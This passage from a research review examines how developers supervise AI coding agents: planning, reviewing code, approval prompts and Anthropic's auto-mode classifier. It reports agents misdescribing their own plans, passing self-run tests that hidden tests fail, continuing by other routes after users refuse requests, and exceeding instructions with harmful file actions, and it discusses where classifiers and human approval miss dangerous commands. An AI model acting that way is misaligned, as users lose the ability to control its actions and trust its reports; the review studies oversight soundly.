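Surveys at Microsoft seem at first to contradict this result. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) studied the most independence that 448 developers would accept from AI, on a scale of five levels. At level 1 the AI has no role, at level 2 it only makes suggestions, at level 3 its work takes effect once the developer approves it, at level 4 it acts unless the developer stops it, and at level 5 it acts alone.

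Of 1,535 answers about particular tasks, 74% stopped at level 3 or below. Compared with development work, the odds of accepting a higher level were 1.67 times as high for testing, code review and security, 0.42 times as high for design and planning, and 0.33 times as high for a group of tasks that included mentoring, communication and learning.

But those ratios describe average shifts, and individual answers varied widely. In the statistical model that produced the ratios, the type of work, the developers' attitudes to each task, and their experience and personality together explained only 7% of the variation. Adding a personal baseline for each developer raised that to 49%. So Choudhuri and colleagues also found large differences between people that the type of work couldn't account for, and the two teams disagree mostly about emphasis.

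Some of the remaining contrast comes from the questions asked. Choudhuri and colleagues covered a wider range of tasks, including mentoring and communication, where many developers wanted no AI at all, so the task could matter more. They also inferred each level from written answers about the role developers wanted AI to play over the next one to three years and what they didn't want it to handle, whereas Wu and colleagues asked about independence that users already allowed. The Microsoft data are also older. Their response counts match those of a survey from July 2025, when agents were much weaker.

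That earlier survey, *AI Where It Matters* (Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues, 2025), helps explain why boredom matters so much. It asked 860 Microsoft developers how they felt about each of their tasks. Almost all (97%) identified with coding, meaning that it suited their interests and their idea of themselves as professionals, but only 31% identified with writing documentation. The more developers identified with a task, the less open they were to AI support with it, yet the more they used AI for it. They seem to have welcomed help with the tedious parts of work they loved while keeping the rest for themselves. One wanted AI to write routine code, and another asked to be left "to do the fun" parts.

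Similarly, developers who felt more accountable for a task were more open to AI support, perhaps because they wanted a second check, but in the study of independence they were less willing to let AI produce the work. One said of code review that "my approval puts my name on it". By contrast, developers facing more demanding tasks were more willing to let AI decide without their sign-off. That is a worrying reason to delegate, because AI doesn't necessarily do demanding tasks well. All these associations were modest, and a single survey can't show that the feelings caused the choices.

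### Work beyond one's own expertise

The Anthropic engineers disagreed about whether to use AI inside or outside the areas they knew well. Some used it for unfamiliar work because learning the area would have taken too long. Others used it only for familiar work so that they could still understand everything Claude did. One security engineer described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", and only someone with experience would have recognised the danger.

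Delegation helps most with work that programmers can't do alone, since the alternative is to spend weeks learning, wait for a specialist or drop the task. But their own checks are likely to catch the fewest mistakes in that work.

By 2026, many developers valued AI for this kind of work. Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, asked Microsoft developers in August 2026 whether AI let them do anything at work that they couldn't do before. Of the 331 whose answers they analysed, 45% mainly described doing familiar work faster, but 36.9% described work that had previously been out of reach or not worth the effort. In 24.2% of the answers, the obstacle had been a lack of skill, knowledge or capacity. One developer who had lacked the skills to build deployment pipelines, the automated steps that put new software into use, could now build them. Another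 no longer depended on colleagues who knew SQL, a language for querying databases.

That 24.2% overstates how often people worked beyond their skill, because it also includes developers who had the skill but too few people to do the work, and others who wanted to write clearer English. The researchers asked people to name something new, and only 8.9% of the developers who received the survey responded. They also didn't assess the quality of the new work. The answers show that working outside one's expertise has become a common and welcome use of AI, but not how safely people do it.

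Choudhuri and colleagues warn that AI can give developers the skill to produce something without the judgement to tell whether it is right. They predict that some developers may become "hollow orchestrators", who keep their role but can no longer follow the work they approve. The survey did not measure this, although one respondent worried about missing more errors as their own knowledge went stale.

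Huang and colleagues observed that developers checked an agent's work differently outside their expertise. Nine who worked within their expertise read every change the agent made. (The paper inconsistently lists one of these nine as also working outside their expertise.) Three who worked on unfamiliar tasks didn't necessarily read the code, but they watched the agent's decisions and tried out the resulting program. Two of these three also refused to let the agent install extra software packages.

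This approach works better for tasks where faults are easy to see. A database specialist who asks an agent for a web page can see that a button is in the wrong place. An Anthropic engineer who built a complex interface this way could also show it to the company's designers, who were surprised at how good it was. But a deployment pipeline can run without errors and still expose a password, and a database query can return a believable total that leaves out half the customers. A programmer who doesn't know the area may not think to look for either fault, and so needs a specialist's review or has to learn enough to check the work properly. Many may be trying to learn. In the Microsoft answers, 35.3% mentioned understanding or learning things faster with AI, though this doesn't show that the respondents learned enough to catch mistakes.

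In the GitHub records, peripheral developers, who knew their projects less well, accepted 19.1% of their agents' changes without running any automated checks, compared with 11.2% for core developers. This gives some reason for concern, though some of the difference may come from projects that had no such checks set up.

General programming experience only partly makes up for not knowing the area. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), more experienced developers tended to read AI code more carefully, but the correlation was a modest 0.27, and most of the increase came at about eight years of experience. One participant with 14 years of experience described their understanding of AI as thin, and another with more than 20 found an early session with an agent "humbling". Someone with long experience of database work can still be new to web design and to the kinds of mistakes that agents make.

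## How programmers review and correct the work of coding agents

A programmer who asks an agent to build a delete button still has to supervise the work until the code is worth keeping. Park and colleagues derived seven stages of this supervision from their sessions with 19 experienced developers.

| Stage | What the developer does | What usually follows |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, limits and approach, often over several drafts | Monitor or wait |
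| Monitor | Watches the agent's reasoning, commands and file changes | Wait, review, or stop and plan again |
| Wait | Turns to other work or takes a break | Monitor or review |
| Review | Compares the finished work with what they wanted | Teach, manual fix, or the next task |
| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct | Monitor or wait |
| Manual fix | Corrects the code by hand | Review |
| Update assets | Records lessons in files and tools for later tasks | The next plan |

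These developers treated review as a separate stage, though Sheridan counted the final assessment as part of monitoring. They rarely finished reviewing in one pass. One developer first checked how many tests passed, then clicked around the new feature more or less at random to see whether it broke.

Dhanorkar and colleagues had earlier divided much the same work into four types: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it as it runs and reviewing its output afterwards. Their *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. All but one used agents several times a week for professional work. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers. Most had generous usage limits, so the price of running an agent hardly affected how they supervised it.

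### Before the agent starts

Some of the 17 developers spent a lot of time on settings. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another maintained a file of standing instructions about the project and called it "the most important asset". Others used the default settings. Most relied on individual task prompts to control the agent, and several felt they had little control over how it worked.

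Planning together catches misunderstandings before there is any code to read. The developer and the agent draft a plan, and the developer corrects it, writing the few crucial lines of code as an example if words aren't enough. It is hard to know how much to spell out. One developer imagined a program for a journey from X to Y with a break at T. An agent may simply add T to the route, but the program needs a new setting for how long the traveller stops there. On a longer job, an agent may also settle a technical question in one part of the project and, hours later, answer it differently in another.

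The developers split large jobs into pieces that they could test separately. A small piece leaves the agent fewer decisions to make, confines its changes to a few files, and limits how much the developer must reread after each fix. Suppose a change takes 20 minutes to read and has two faults, and the developer finds the second only after the agent has fixed the first. If the change is a single piece, the developer reads it three times, which takes 60 minutes. If it is split into four pieces that take five minutes each, the developer reads all four once and rereads one piece after each fix, which takes 30 minutes.

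Splitting the work into four pieces means writing four sets of instructions. If each set takes five minutes, the totals are 65 minutes for the single piece and 50 for the four. With one fault, both approaches take 45 minutes, and with none, splitting takes 15 minutes longer. Small pieces therefore suit an agent that often needs correcting, and a better model justifies larger ones. The calculation also assumes that the pieces don't affect one another. Faults in how they fit together appear only when the developer reviews the whole.

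A year later, Reddit users described more elaborate plans. Park and colleagues analysed 102 threads from May to August 2026, mostly in forums for users of Claude Code and Codex. Contributors listed what the agent should build and what it must leave alone, named the files it could change, and wrote a one-line test for when the work was done. Some had two models write competing plans or criticise each other's. One contributor said that good plans let agents run for days without interruption and still produce clean code. These practices may be far from typical, because people with such stories are more likely to post them and the researchers picked the threads that discussed supervision most.

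### While the agent works

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in 2025 rarely watched an agent as it worked. Most did not deliberately read its reasoning, and those who looked at it did so quickly. The researchers suggest that small tasks made watching unnecessary, because the agent soon finished and the developer could review the result. Some developers noticed problems from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run, but by then the problems could be hard to correct. One found that an agent given new directions midway "doesn't get back on track", so this developer would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

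Session records from 2026 also show agents working mostly in short runs. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects whose developers chose to publish their logs through a tool called Entire. In sessions with Claude Code, the agent typically worked for about 20 seconds before returning control to the user, and nine in ten runs ended within a minute and a half. Only one run in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. These developers are early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own project.

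Users interrupted 4.5% of the agent's turns. In 14.7% of those turns, the agent had just presented a finished plan, although this step made up only 0.1% of all its actions. Stopping at that point loses little work because the agent hasn't yet changed any code.

In Wu and colleagues' survey of agent users, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. That answer would also fit someone who glances at the screen now and then, so it doesn't necessarily show more attention than the interviews found. Users stepped in mainly because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Reviewing the work later would still reveal most of the more common problems, with some work discarded, but it can't undo a destructive command.

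### How thoroughly developers read

The 17 interviewed developers talked more about reviewing finished work than about any other form of supervision. One read and approved every line of production code, explaining that colleagues make decisions in meetings that rely on someone knowing exactly how the code works. Reading every line is therefore useful even when it turns up no errors. Another developer, working on existing systems, sometimes reviewed agent code more strictly than code written by a person.

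Programmers check prototypes loosely because a failure there does little harm. But if they skip reading the code at first, they may still have to read it later. One developer who let agents "run wild" on prototypes also spent "quite a bit of time" working out how agent-written code worked when trying to make very small changes, such as altering a font size.

Wu and colleagues asked how people reviewed agent code, and respondents could choose several answers.

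| Way of reviewing | Share |
|---|---|
| Comparing the output with the requirements | 63% |
| Inspecting the changes | 56% |
| Understanding the approach behind the changes | 53% |
| Relying on automated tests | 38% |
| Relying on another developer | 21% |
| Relying on another AI tool | 12% |

About half of respondents (52%) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents produced, but 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with it. At least a fifth must have said both.

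The most common difficulty was reviewing large changes, reported by 55% of respondents, while 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. The true share may well be higher, since respondents were reporting on their own behavior.

### Four shortcuts and how they fail

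The interviewed developers had more code than they could comfortably read, so they relied on four shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, but they didn't measure how many errors the developers missed. Research on coding agents gives some idea of where each shortcut fails.

Several developers reviewed the agent's plan instead of its work. One read the plan, objected to anything that looked wrong, and didn't care what the agent did in between. This saves a lot of reading if the agent follows the plan, but it may not. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs in which agents tried to fix bugs. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, change the code and test the change. Agents sometimes skipped steps or took them out of order, and compliance was 13% lower on average on a harder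 set of problems. Reminding the agent of the plan every few steps reduced the violations. The models were fairly weak, such as GPT-5 mini, and the plan was much more general than one a developer has worked out for a particular feature, so current agents may well do better.

An agent can also be wrong about what its own plan achieves. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent extending cattrs, a software library that turns raw data into structured objects and lets programmers supply their own conversion functions. The agent said it would build a separate route for partly invalid data, and that this route could still use those functions. An AI reviewer tested the claim with a function that always returned 999. The old route returned 999, but the new one returned 1 because it bypassed the programmer's function. A developer who read only the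 agent's announcement would have seen no sign of this fault.

Passing tests are stronger evidence than a plan because the code has to run. One developer thought that nobody would need to look at the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured everything the designers wanted. Those conditions are hard to meet. An agent can build the same misunderstanding into both the code and the tests. Agents also write tests and use the results while repairing the code. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this makes it harder to distinguish the checks that guide a repair from an independent check of the result.

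*Done, But Still Working* (2026) covers 893 runs in which Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model, had passed tests that it chose and ran itself, and compares those passes with the results of hidden tests. When the agent had run the file or module that the hidden tests belonged to, 28% of its repairs still failed them. When it had run other tests from the project, or only a script of its own, 40% failed. A stronger model would probably do better, but a programmer who sees only passes can't tell which repairs are bad. Failed tests are more useful, and developers used them to decide which parts of the code to read.

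A quick review works best for catching structural faults. One developer scanned the name and inputs of every function and asked the agent about any that seemed unnecessary. Another had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change, to check that the main parts were present and connected. Neither method would reveal a wrong condition inside a function. The first developer also skimmed the agent's reasoning and saw that the work matched it. This only shows that the agent did what it said, and its reasoning may rest on a false assumption.

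*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) traced two-thirds of 188 failed repairs to a crucial false claim by the agent. In one, the agent assumed that a permission check covered every change to a playlist. It covered only changes to the tracks, so other users could still overwrite a public playlist's other details. Skimming the agent's reasoning is a poor way to find such claims. The agents made about 25 false claims per failed run, and only about one of them led directly to a fault, so a mistake that a reader spots is probably harmless.

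Developers also trusted agents on subjects they didn't know. One said of unfamiliar libraries, "I usually will have to trust the model". Another released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit". This developer reviewed all the code but may have caught few of its errors. Dhanorkar and colleagues see signs of automation bias here, though neither developer described ignoring evidence of an error, and both lacked the knowledge to recognise it. Such trust is safest where a mistake would be obvious and do little harm, like a misplaced button on a web page.

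One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence of a correct answer when the agents tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each is wrong 20% of the time and any two wrong answers match. If their errors are independent, both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so an answer they agree on has about a 6% chance of being wrong. If they fail on exactly the same tasks, that chance is 20%, the same as with one agent.

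### Handing the review to another agent

The Reddit contributors delegated review more than any other stage of supervision. Some used models from different companies, hoping they would miss different problems. Others ran separate passes for security, missing tests and needless complexity. In one setup, a reviewing agent sent problems back to the agent that wrote the code until the reviewer found no more. The developer could then focus on what the agents had missed.

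When an AI reviews code, somebody still has to judge its comments. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined developers' responses to 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, an AI reviewer, on public projects. Developers rejected 56.3% of the comments and accepted 36.4%. Many of the rejected comments were false alarms, repeated something already known, or went beyond the purpose of the change.

AI reviewers also miss many problems. Luo and colleagues had a model compare agents' code with reference solutions and list 882 problems, then had AI reviewers check the code without seeing the list. Reviewers who saw the changes and the rest of the project raised 23% of the problems on average. They raised 26% when given the full record of how the agent had worked, and 30% when given an organised map of that record. Some of the listed problems may be harmless differences from the reference solution,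 so the reviewers may have done better than these figures suggest. Even so, an AI reviewer finding no problems is weak evidence that the code is sound.

### Prompting again or fixing by hand

When developers find a fault in an agent's work, they can tell the agent to correct it or fix it themselves. The developers whom Park and colleagues observed made the change themselves when it was simple or when they expected further prompting to be inefficient. One Reddit contributor made "surgical edits" that would have taken longer to describe than to make. Another found it "mentally much less taxing" to write the code by hand than to keep asking for the same result.

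Each failed attempt should make a developer more willing to take over. Suppose a new prompt takes two minutes to write, the result takes five to check, and each attempt has a 70% chance of success. Prompting will then take an expected 7 / 0.7 = 10 minutes, which is less than the 15 minutes needed for a manual fix. But after two failures, the developer may suspect that the agent doesn't understand the problem. If the chance of success now looks more like 35%, prompting will take an expected 20 more minutes, so the manual fix is quicker regardless of the time already spent.

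Developers have other reasons for choosing to prompt the agent for revisions or make them by hand. Of the nine developers whom Huang and colleagues saw reading every change, five prompted the agent and four edited by hand. One who prompted wanted to "keep everything in the chat context", presumably so that later instructions could build on it. One who edited by hand expected to save time by not having to explain everything again later. Manual work can also help developers maintain their understanding of the code. A Reddit contributor periodically rewrote one risky function without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head".

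Programmers seem to fix agents' work by hand much less often than they re-prompt. Park and colleagues found 1,114 relevant passages in the first 30 Reddit threads they analysed. Of these, 366 concerned review, 127 concerned teaching the agent and only 40 concerned manual fixes. Programmers may find manual fixes too ordinary to post about, but the session records also contain a lot of re-prompting.

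In sessions with Claude Code, Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back in 45.7% of their prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Including interruptions, the total was 50.2%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Work on user interfaces had one of the highest pushback rates, at 74%, perhaps because faults there are easy to see. The exact rates are uncertain because an AI model sorted the prompts, and in a test it agreed with human judges only 79% of the time about whether a prompt was pushback. Pushback also includes cases where users changed their minds, so the total doesn't mean that half of the agents' work was wrong.

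### What users keep

Baumann and colleagues also compared agents' edits with the code that users committed (saved to the project's history). The table shows what happened to the lines agents wrote. "Shared work" means that both the user and the agent wrote some of the committed code, and the last column covers sessions in which the agent wrote at least 99% of it.

| What happened to the agent's lines | Both kinds of session | Shared work | Agent wrote nearly everything |
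|---|---|---|---|
| User kept them | 59.4% | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| Agent rewrote them | 8.1% | 9.3% | 6.2% |
| User deleted them | 29.8% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| User overwrote them by hand | 2.7% | 3.1% | 2.1% |

Users deleted about 11 times as many lines of agent code as they overwrote, so when they didn't want the code, they mostly threw it away instead of repairing it line by line. The method also counts code as deleted if the user moved it to another file or restructured it, but this was uncommon. In a check of 100 deletions, 92 had not reappeared in any form. A more serious problem is that the records omit sessions whose output users abandoned entirely, which makes agents look more useful than they are.

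The share of lines that users kept rose from 44.3% in the April 2026 release of the data to 59.4% in the September release. Better agents may explain part of the rise. But the number of projects more than tripled between the releases, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%, so the figures describe rather different groups of users and tools.

Users kept more of the code when the agent wrote nearly everything. The agent may have done better work in those sessions, or users may have checked it less closely. Security checks give some support to the second explanation. Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known insecure patterns, on each project before and after every commit. When the agent wrote nearly everything, commits introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 in shared work and 0.12 when people wrote all the code.

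These are possible weaknesses flagged by a program. A third of the warnings were about referring to an outside build tool by a version label that its owner can later attach to different code. People who let an agent write everything may also work on different kinds of project, so the comparison can't show that lighter review caused the difference. The difference still matters because sessions in which the agent wrote nearly everything rose from under 20% of the total in February to more than 50% in the most recent months.

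Code can also need more work after users have committed it. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that projects kept agent-written code less often than human-written code and changed it more afterwards.

### Lessons for the next task

Developers try to prevent recurring faults by updating their assets, the last of Park and colleagues' seven stages. In Sheridan's account, the supervisor learned from a finished job, but users of coding agents also write the lesson down where the agent can read it. One Reddit contributor kept a file of every mistake the agent made. Another, tired of writing the same review comments, built an automatic check for the problem that ran before each commit.

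Written guidance is easy to add, but an agent may neglect it as a session grows longer. Some developers therefore use hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set points. One developer's hook ran the most relevant test after every edit and reported any failure before the agent could build more edits on a broken one.

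## How closely people look before approving an agent's actions

An agent's actions are harder to check than its code, which stays in the project for the programmer to read later. While building a delete button, the agent may install software, open a file of passwords or change the live customer database. By the time the programmer reads the code, these actions have already happened, and the code may show no trace of them. To prevent harm, the programmer has to predict what an action will do and judge it before it runs, usually in the middle of other work.

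In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, 207 of which described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. In 42% of those 207, the harm reached beyond the project, for example to system files or personal documents. Among the reports that showed whether users could recover, 40% involved some permanent loss. Version control can restore earlier code but not files outside the project, and nothing can make a leaked password secret again. People mostly report the bad cases, so these figures don't show how often agents cause harm.

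### How a permission prompt works

The AI model inside a coding agent can't run anything itself. It writes a request, such as a command to alter a database, and the program around it checks the request against rules that may allow it, forbid it or require the user's approval. If the rules require approval, the program pauses and shows a permission prompt. The user can approve the action once, approve it and ask not to see similar prompts again, or refuse. The program carries out an approved action and returns the result to the model, which then makes its next request.

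After a user refuses a request, the agent often looks for another way to finish the task. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners. One had refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking but kept working, and the user couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals.

Users can choose how often an agent needs their approval. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code's Manual mode requires approval for most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, but not for reading files in the project folder. Other modes approve file edits automatically, let a second AI model review actions, or skip nearly all prompts. A "don't ask again" option can also permit more than the user expects. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a Codex approval prompt for replacing one word in one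 file. It includes an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that can also rewrite many other files.

Approval prompts often give users little information for judging an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most prompts in commercial products show only a command on a single line, but prompts for file edits can show every proposed change. The command `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Zhong and colleagues identify uninformative prompts as a contributing cause in 31 of their reports, and auto-approval in 80.

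### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Wu and colleagues surveyed agent users about how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Most (64%) said they often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for accessing the internet and other outside services.

| Group | Often approved at least one type of action without close review |
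|---|---|
| Carefully reviewed most or all agent code | 61% |
| Other developers | 67% |
| Knew of a security or privacy incident or bad practice involving agents | 70% |
| Reported no such knowledge | 43% |

In the survey, the odds of often approving some kind of action without a close look were 0.77 times as high for careful code reviewers as for other developers (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 1.42). This difference could easily be chance. Careful reviewers may be considerably more careful about actions than other developers, or slightly less careful, but the survey could not detect which. Well over half of them often approve some kind of action without looking closely.

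Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review. Wu and colleagues compared autonomy in 11 development activities with approval of the seven types of action and found this pattern in 48 of the 77 pairs, with weak to moderate correlations (0.16 to 0.43). These developers were also no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting what the agent could access.

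Inspecting code changes was the habit most clearly linked to greater care. Developers who did this were less likely to approve four types of action without close review: reading sensitive files, accessing personal or confidential data, changing the configuration of live systems, and running destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a list of changes gives people something concrete to check. Cautious people may also be more likely both to inspect code changes and to review these actions closely.

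The result about incidents is the most surprising and the easiest to overinterpret. It held after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, but they didn't measure how many prompts each person received. People who receive hundreds may skip more of them and also see more go wrong. Some may have learned about incidents by causing one, and others may know enough about the dangers to admit that a quick glance isn't a close review. Wu and colleagues also didn't ask which commands users had already allowed in their settings, so one developer may have been describing many harmless prompts and another only the risky ones that remained.

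These findings give teams a reason not to rely on warnings alone, especially since the 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than others for six of the seven types of action. The findings don't show that learning about incidents makes people careless.

### Why people stop reading

Salerno and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey, in which 107 practitioners answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission prompts carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Another said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. Deadlines also made people less careful, as did working in a sandbox, an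 isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach.

More than three-quarters of respondents said they looked harder at prompts asking to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. If they do, skimming the rest carries little risk, but they first have to notice which prompts are dangerous.

### How many dangerous commands people stop

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. These rates alone don't show that people approved without reading, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if only one in 100 deserved refusal. The rate may also have risen because agents made fewer bad requests, or because different users were still seeing prompts.

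Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they didn't approve everything automatically. But a plan leaves more room for disagreement than a command to run tests, and rejecting one may be a way to ask for changes.

To measure the catch rate, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block an action.

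The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, so the remaining counts can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' decisions to the classifier's would have stopped only six more commands, about 5% of those the classifier missed.

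Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat. Fatigue may explain the drop, although people who got through 50 prompts may have already been clicking faster at the start. But fatigue can't explain why about five in six testers approved a dangerous command even early on.

The testers had no project or data of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful than people at work, and the catch rate in ordinary use may be higher. The experiment also does not show how many harmless commands the classifier would block, and Anthropic sells the product that did better. Still, the difference of 75 percentage points is large enough that a good deal of error would not change which did better.

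### Rules written in advance

If people read approval prompts badly, they might do better to decide what to allow before the agent starts. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, appointments and travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

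One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model handled eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven unwanted ones. A third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private data.

The people who wrote rules blocked 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% for those who approved each action and 54% for those helped by the model. After adjustment, the gap between rules and case-by-case approval was 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32). The gap between rules and model assistance wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

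The rules failed mainly because most of them still left the decision to participants, who chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When prompted, they approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under the rules. A rule of "never" for private data would have blocked two unwanted actions without blocking anything useful, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Participants couldn't have known this when they wrote the rules, so "ask" was an understandable choice.

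It is unclear why people with rules approved more. They may have felt that the rules already protected them, but Yan didn't test this, and all three groups reported similar feelings of control. Rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 11, but did not reliably save time once the minutes spent writing the rules were included. They might save more time over weeks of use.

In Yan's study, people who had to approve each action stopped 60% of the unwanted ones, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but differences in the prompts may explain part of the gap. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of which concerned unwanted actions, and each prompt described the consequences in plain language. Programmers may see dozens of harmless commands before a dangerous one, and they have to work out the consequences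 themselves.

### Handing approval to a classifier

Anthropic responded to its results by taking most of these decisions away from users. On 14 August 2026, it began making auto mode, in which the classifier reviews actions, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already chosen another default could keep it. In newer versions, auto mode is also the default on other plans for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, a code editor.

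The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's requested actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might make a bad action sound reasonable. Edits inside the project skip the classifier because version control can reverse them. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

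The classifier did worse in an earlier test than in the August experiment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond an agent's instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't necessarily permit the agent to overwrite the project's history.

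Users have an advantage in judging an agent's actions because they know what they meant. Testers had little chance to use that advantage in the August experiment, since the planted commands were dangerous whatever the tester wanted. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and in August it still recommended that users review changes to those systems themselves.

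Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. They may have kept manual approval for riskier work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

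Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that a classifier is better than constant approval prompts but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison wants more independent tests and doubts that any classifier could stop an agent from installing a malicious package if a project's instructions present it as a normal part of running the tests. In one outside test that Yan mentions, automated permission systems missed some overreach by agents when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

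### Empty ritual or saved attention

The experiment makes it hard to defend routine approval as a safety check. A programmer who approves a clearly dangerous command five times out of six gets little protection from the approval prompt and may feel falsely secure. The prompt also lets a company say that a human approved the action.

Users may still be right not to read every prompt. Suppose that reading one carefully takes ten seconds and catches 80% of dangerous requests, and that one request in 1,000 is dangerous. Users would then spend about three and a half hours reading for each dangerous request they catch, so reading is worthwhile only if a catch saves more time than that. Many mistakes inside a project take less time to undo. Users may prevent more trouble by spending the time on the plan or the finished code, and the high rejection rate for plans suggests that they do pay attention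 to plans.

Skimming approval prompts is defensible when the user can see and reverse an action's effects later, but not when the action could leak a password or wipe a database. Nobody has shown that users who skim prompts make up for it elsewhere. Wu and colleagues leave open whether developers review approval requests less carefully when they watch the agent closely, and their results on autonomy show no sign of a trade-off with other safeguards.

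Users would have more reason to read approval prompts if tools asked for approval less often. If a tool could screen out 98% of requests without losing any dangerous ones, one in 20 of the remaining prompts would be dangerous, and reading them would be worthwhile if catching a dangerous one saved just over four minutes. No real filter is that good, but even a rough one would make reading the prompts more worthwhile.

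Zhong and colleagues propose asking for the user's approval only before actions that can't be undone. Their experimental system, YoloFS, holds an agent's file changes in a temporary layer until the user accepts them, but asks before the agent reads sensitive files. The user can then judge most actions by their results, much like code. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the changes stayed in the temporary layer, where the user could still reject them. YoloFS doesn't help with actions outside the file system, such as sending an email or changing a remote database.

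## How doctors, lawyers, consultants and scientists divide the work

Programmers can run an agent's code to see what it does, and version control lets them undo most of its changes. Other professions often have neither advantage. A consultant can't test a recommendation before the client acts on it, and a radiologist may not learn for two years that they missed a tumour. The effort needed for checking also varies widely within each profession, so it matters which parts of a job people hand over.

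### Consultants and office workers

The best-known experiment on AI in consulting, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write prompts. About half of them did 18 tasks that suited the model, the first of which was to suggest ideas for a new shoe. Those with AI completed 12.2% more of the tasks, worked 25.1% faster and gave better answers.

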